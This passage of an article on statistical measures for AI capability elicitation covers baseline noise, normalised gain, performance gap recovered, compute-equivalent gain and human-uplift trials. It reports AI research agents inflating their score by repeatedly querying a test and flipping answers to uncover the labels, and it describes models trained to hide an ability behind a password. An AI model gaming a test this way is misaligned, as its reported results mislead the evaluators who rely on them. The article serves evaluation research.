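A second baseline run is useful even when nobody has selected the tasks. Chandrahas points out that when the same model is tested twice with some randomness in its answers, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running the baseline twice shows how large a "gain" appears when nothing has changed.

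*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model as a null test. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so standard error formulas can't replace this test.

Repeating the baseline run matters most for measures that divide by the baseline score, such as fold change. If the model has a 5% chance of success on every task, five runs of 40 tasks will produce about ten successes. The chance of no successes, which would leave fold change undefined, is less than 1 in 20,000. Extra runs of the elicited model alone wouldn't have this benefit, because most of the uncertainty in fold change comes from the low baseline.

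### Equal effort on both conditions

A baseline can also be low because nobody tried to improve it. Suppose a new prompt raises the true pass rate on 40 tasks from 5% to 25%, and the evaluator tries 20 equally good versions of the new prompt but only one of the old. The best new version will typically solve about 15 tasks instead of the expected 10, so the gain looks like 13 tasks when it is really eight. If the evaluator also tries 20 versions of the old prompt, the best will typically solve five, and the apparent gain falls to 10. Equal tuning removes only part of the bias, because scores vary more by chance at a pass rate of 25% than at 5%, so held-out tasks are still necessary.

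Unequal numbers of attempts can distort the measured gain more. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 23% chance of at least one success in five. If the evaluator allows one attempt per task at baseline and counts the best of five with the new prompt, the model will go from about two solved tasks to about nine even if the prompt has no effect. This gives a g of 0.19, a d of 0.53 and a fold change of 4.5, almost the same as on benchmark A. Extra attempts are a legitimate form of elicitation, but to measure what the prompt contributed, an evaluator has to allow five attempts at baseline too.

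## Which measure suits which decision about elicited capability

The right measure to publish depends on the decision it will inform. A developer choosing a prompt and a regulator worried about a dangerous ability can need different figures from the same 40 results, and some decisions don't require a measure of gain at all.

### Choosing a method on one benchmark

When two elicitation methods start from the same baseline on the same tasks, every measure calculated from the pass rates ranks them the same way, because only the later score differs. A developer can therefore skip calculating the gain and compare the two later scores task by task.

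Suppose a second method solves 13 of benchmark A's 40 tasks, compared with 10 for the first. It solves six tasks that the first method failed and fails three that the first solved. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.51 for those nine tasks, so the developer has little reason to prefer the second method and might as well choose the cheaper one. Testing each method against the baseline wouldn't show this, because both could clearly beat the baseline without differing much from each other.

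To judge whether a method is worth its cost, the developer also needs to know how much it helps. The percentage-point gain is usually enough. NVIDIA calls this gain Skill Lift and uses it to report how much AI agents' work improves with skills, which are the same kind of instruction folders that SkillsBench tests.

In August 2026 results covering more than 300 skills, the average correctness score rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, while security rose from 97 to 98. Normalised gain would be 0.76 for correctness and 0.33 for security, and the security figure makes a one-point change look like a substantial improvement.

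NVIDIA ran 85% of the skills with only one attempt per task and published no confidence intervals. The averages come from thousands of trials, so they are probably steady, but luck may account for much of the lift for a single skill.

Another of NVIDIA's scores, discoverability, rose from 42 to 82. It partly measures whether the agent finds and loads the right skill, which is impossible when no skill is installed, so some of the 40-point gain is built into the scoring. Rescaling the gain wouldn't fix that. Before calculating any gain, an evaluator should check that the model could have earned full marks at baseline.

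### Comparing models with different baselines

Benchmarks A and B showed that the ranking of two models with different baselines can depend on the measure. Someone who only wants to use the better model can again ignore the gains and compare the later scores. An evaluator who wants to know whether both models were elicited equally thoroughly instead needs an estimate of how high each could score.

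Performance gap recovered, or PGR, uses such an estimate. It comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the people. First they trained the weak model on correct answers and recorded its score. Then they trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. Finally they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, and its score served as the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their measure as

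PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

where "weak-to-strong" is the score of the strong model that learned from the weak one. PGR is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as the copy trained on correct answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. With an extra training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80%.

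The formula is normalised gain with the ceiling's score in place of 100%, so unsolvable tasks don't lower the result if the ceiling model can't solve them either. Burns and colleagues take the "before" and "after" scores from two different models, but an evaluator can apply the formula to one model by fine-tuning a copy on correct answers and using the copy's score as the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is 12 of 40 tasks for the model tested on benchmark A and 36 of 40 for the one tested on B. Elicitation took the first model from 2 solved tasks to 10, a gain of 8 out of a possible 10, so its PGR is 0.80. The second went from 20 to 25, a gain of 5 out of a possible 16, so its PGR is 0.31. Their normalised gains were nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.25, but the second model could still gain 11 tasks, compared with 2 for the first.

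That conclusion depends on the ceiling being accurate. The fine-tuned score shows what one training method could achieve with the available data, and a better method might achieve more. Hofstätter and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability until the user gives a password. The score with the password is then a natural ceiling, so PGR is well suited to comparing methods that try to recover the ability without the password.

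### When the gap is small

PGR becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. If the baseline is 20 of 40 tasks and the ceiling is 22, a later score of 21 gives a PGR of 0.5, and solving one task more or fewer changes it to 1 or 0.

PGR can also vary between longer tests. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports scores on 500 and on 5,000 mathematics problems. The weak model scored 11.4% on the shorter test and 9.34% on the longer one, and the ceilings were 19.6% and 20.12%. A strong model that scored 15.5% on both would have a PGR of 0.50 on the first and 0.57 on the second. On the shorter test, the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is only 8.2 points, so one problem changes PGR by more than 0.02.

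The gap can also be negative, when the weak model outscores the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case and leaves it blank for one pair of models on two of four benchmarks.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a pair of small models partly because their scores were far apart, which makes performance gap recovered (PGR) less noisy. The task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel for five days reached 0.97.

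The agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, which may have inflated their score. Some tried many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring one. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct labels. The best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Nobody could have predicted that figure from the PGR, because PGR describes the gap between one pair of models.

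### Pooling results from several benchmarks

Benchmarks made of pass/fail tasks share a scale, so a reviewer can average their percentage-point gains. The reviewer should report the separate results beside the average, because the average can hide a wide range. In NVIDIA's tests, the average lift for a product's skills ranged from about 2 to 46 points.

A reviewer needs another unit when one benchmark counts solved tasks and another measures, for example, how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Cohen's d is one candidate, if the standard deviations describe the same unit of analysis. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed another, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount:

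1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure its score again with the elicitation method.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, when prompted to reason step by step, did better on a set of school mathematics problems than the 540-billion-parameter version did without such a prompt. The larger version took about nine times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain from the prompt is about 9. This estimate is probably too high, because Google trained the larger version on too little text for its size, and a better-trained one would have been harder to match.

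Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The AI Security Institute's range of 5 to 20 probably comes from these results. If so, the range understates them, since many of the figures were lower bounds.

If scores rise by s points for each tenfold increase in computation, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(gain in points / s)

so this measure also divides the gain by something, in this case the improvement that extra training would bring. When extra training hardly helps, s is close to zero and the result explodes. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 400 for a program that lets a model search through many possible actions before answering a question. The program raised the score by 39 points, and s was 15, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If s had been 12, the answer would have been about 1,800, and if it had been 18, about 150. Their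 largest estimate, for fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, was 1,200,000. They considered some of these figures implausible and put more trust in the general pattern than in any single estimate.

The measure is meaningless if no model can do the task without the method, however much training it has had. Davidson and colleagues say they left out many agent programs for this reason. The same problem probably rules out benchmarks where every unaided model scores close to zero.

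Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the idea to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training computation of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much training computation would match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times the computation used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because reasoning models also write much longer answers, so the gain combines the effect of training with that of extra computation when answering.

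The compute-equivalent gain also depends on the size of the model, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of training computation, and any single figure as its value at one point. A reviewer who pools such figures should give the scale at which each one holds. Multiplying the gains of several methods may overstate their combined effect, because Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns.

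### Fold change in trials with people

Human-uplift trials compare people who have AI with a control group who don't. The control group serves the same purpose as the baseline in an elicitation study. Researchers often report the result as a fold change, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Medical statisticians call this the risk ratio.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on a series of tasks. Four of the 77 who could use language models completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The fold change was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

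The difference was −1.4 percentage points. Combining the two groups' Wilson intervals gives a range from about −10 to +7 points. This range is easier to interpret than the interval for fold change, which runs from a fourfold fall to a 2.6-fold rise.

The next table keeps the four successes in the AI group and changes only the control group.

| Successes in control group, of 76 | Fold change | Difference in percentage points |
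|---|---|---|
| 5 (the actual result) | 0.79 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | +1.2 |
| 1 | 3.9 | +3.9 |
| 0 | infinite | +5.2 |

A control group with a true success rate of 6.6% would have three or fewer successes about a quarter of the time. Chance results from a few people could therefore turn an apparent decline into an apparent rise. If only one person in the control group succeeded, a newspaper could report that AI had made people four times as likely to succeed.

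To deal with the low counts, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated a 1.4-fold increase for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also recorded how far people got. Few people in either group finished, but the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On hard benchmarks, evaluators of language models can also record which stages of a task a model completes, as long as they define the stages before seeing the results.

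Fold changes are also easy to confuse with odds ratios. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, but the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a fold change of about 3.5. The odds ratio and fold change are fairly close here because both accuracy rates are low. From a baseline of 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy to 81%, a fold change of only 1.6.

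Their separate tests also show that fold change favours low starting points. On one test the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on another from 10.4% to 41.3%. The first rise is larger by fold change (5.4 against 4.0), but the second is larger in percentage points (31 against 23).

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks for effect sizes with confidence intervals and sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. It also criticises AI companies and institutes for defining "uplift" in contradictory ways; OpenAI, for example, sometimes uses the word for changes between versions of a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, recommends stating what size of effect a trial has the power to detect. By the usual approximation, a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', with a control rate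 of 6.6% and a one-sided test at the 5% level, has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 20%, so it would often miss a real doubling of the control rate.

### Judging whether a model has reached a level of concern

Suppose a safety policy requires extra protection once a model can solve half the tasks on a benchmark of dangerous abilities. A model that rises from 5% to 25% gains more percentage points than one that rises from 50% to 62.5%, but only the second is above 50%. For this decision, the evaluator needs the score after elicitation and an upper bound on it.

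The Wilson interval for 10 of 40 tasks runs from 14% to 40%, so a model with a true rate of 50% would be unlikely to score this low by chance. If the threshold were 35%, the evaluator couldn't rule out that the model had already crossed it. For 25 of 40, the interval runs from 47% to 76%.

These intervals account for chance but not for weak elicitation, which could make the whole interval too low. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best elicitation methods available and treating the result as a lower bound, because later methods may raise it. They also suggest a safety buffer, acting at a score below the one that would be dangerous. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

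Such a rule needs many attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on a task will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The chance that it fails every attempt drops below 5% only at 29 attempts, so the single attempts on benchmark A would not be enough to apply the rule.

METR (2024), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a more practical way to allow for better elicitation. Under its guidelines, the evaluator aims to estimate what moderate effort could achieve without doing all the work in advance. The evaluator tries basic elicitation, examines the remaining failures and handles them according to how easily further work could fix them, then writes a report that addresses any warning signs and states whether the evaluation is valid.

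On benchmark A, suppose 6 of the 30 remaining failures came from a tool crash or an answer in the wrong format. Counting these six as solved gives 16 of 40, or 40%, with an interval from 26% to 55%, so the evaluator can no longer rule out a true rate of 50%. Some of the six might have failed anyway, so the evaluator should report the adjusted score next to the measured one, with the reason for each change.

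The gain has a minor role in this decision. If the first serious attempt at elicitation added 20 points and the next three methods added nothing, a large further rise is less likely than if every method was still helping. However, people have found hidden abilities in models long after release, so a run of failed methods doesn't prove that the limit is near. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments may also help forecast what later models will do.

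The same applies to trials with people. If the concern is how many novices could complete a dangerous procedure, the success rate of the group with AI matters more than its ratio to the control group's rate. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the main sequence, with a Wilson interval from 2% to 13%. Comparing this with the control group's rate shows how much of it is due to AI, which helps in deciding whether restricting the model would help.

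### A complete report for benchmark A

A report that serves all these readers has to start with the counts, because readers can calculate most of the other measures from them. The next table is an example for benchmark A. Both the results and the details of effort are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 pass/fail tasks, chosen without using this model's results |
| Solved at baseline | 2 of 40 (5%, 95% interval 1% to 17%) |
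| Solved after elicitation | 10 of 40 (25%, 95% interval 14% to 40%) |
| Newly solved / lost | 9 / 1 |
| Percentage-point gain | 20 (95% interval 4 to 34) |
| Attempts | One per task in each condition, with a two-hour limit |
| Effort | One day of work and three prompt wordings per condition, compared on ten separate practice tasks |
| Methods that failed | Internet access, which made no difference on the practice tasks |
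| Remaining failures | 30, of which 6 look easy to fix |
| Additional: normalised gain | 0.21 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.34), from total pass rates, with 40 of 40 as the maximum |
| Additional: Cohen's d | 0.58 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.97), pooled, with single attempts as the unit |

The interval for the gain isn't centred on 20 because it is a Bonett–Price interval. The evaluator chose the prompts on separate practice tasks, so the interval needs no correction for picking the best of three.

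The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly to save colleagues from repeating failed work. The line on failed methods also helps a reader judge whether 25% is near the model's limit. The line on effort matters because, as the Institute points out, malicious users differ in skill, knowledge and computing resources. A day's work on prompts may show what a competent amateur could achieve, but it is weak evidence of what a well-funded team could achieve in months.

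The table leaves out fold change. Readers can calculate it by dividing 10 by 2, but a headline figure of 5 would not show that the interval runs from 1.25 to 20. The table also omits PGR and the compute-equivalent gain because both need further experiments. PGR requires a fine-tuned copy of the model, and the compute-equivalent gain requires a family of models of different sizes.

A report could also omit normalised gain and Cohen's d, since anyone can calculate them from the counts. But printing them with their definitions prevents mistakes, because other versions of the two measures give 0.80 and 0.92 for the same results.

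The strongest reason to keep Cohen's d is that someone may later want to combine results from benchmark A with results from tests that aren't scored pass/fail, such as essays marked out of 100. But they would need standard deviations from those tests, calculated for a comparable unit, and few evaluators publish them.

The case for keeping normalised gain is stronger. If another team tested the same ability with multiple-choice questions, normalised gain is the only measure of improvement in the table that would stay about the same despite guessing, provided the model guessed equally often before and after elicitation. The two teams could therefore compare their normalised gains directly.
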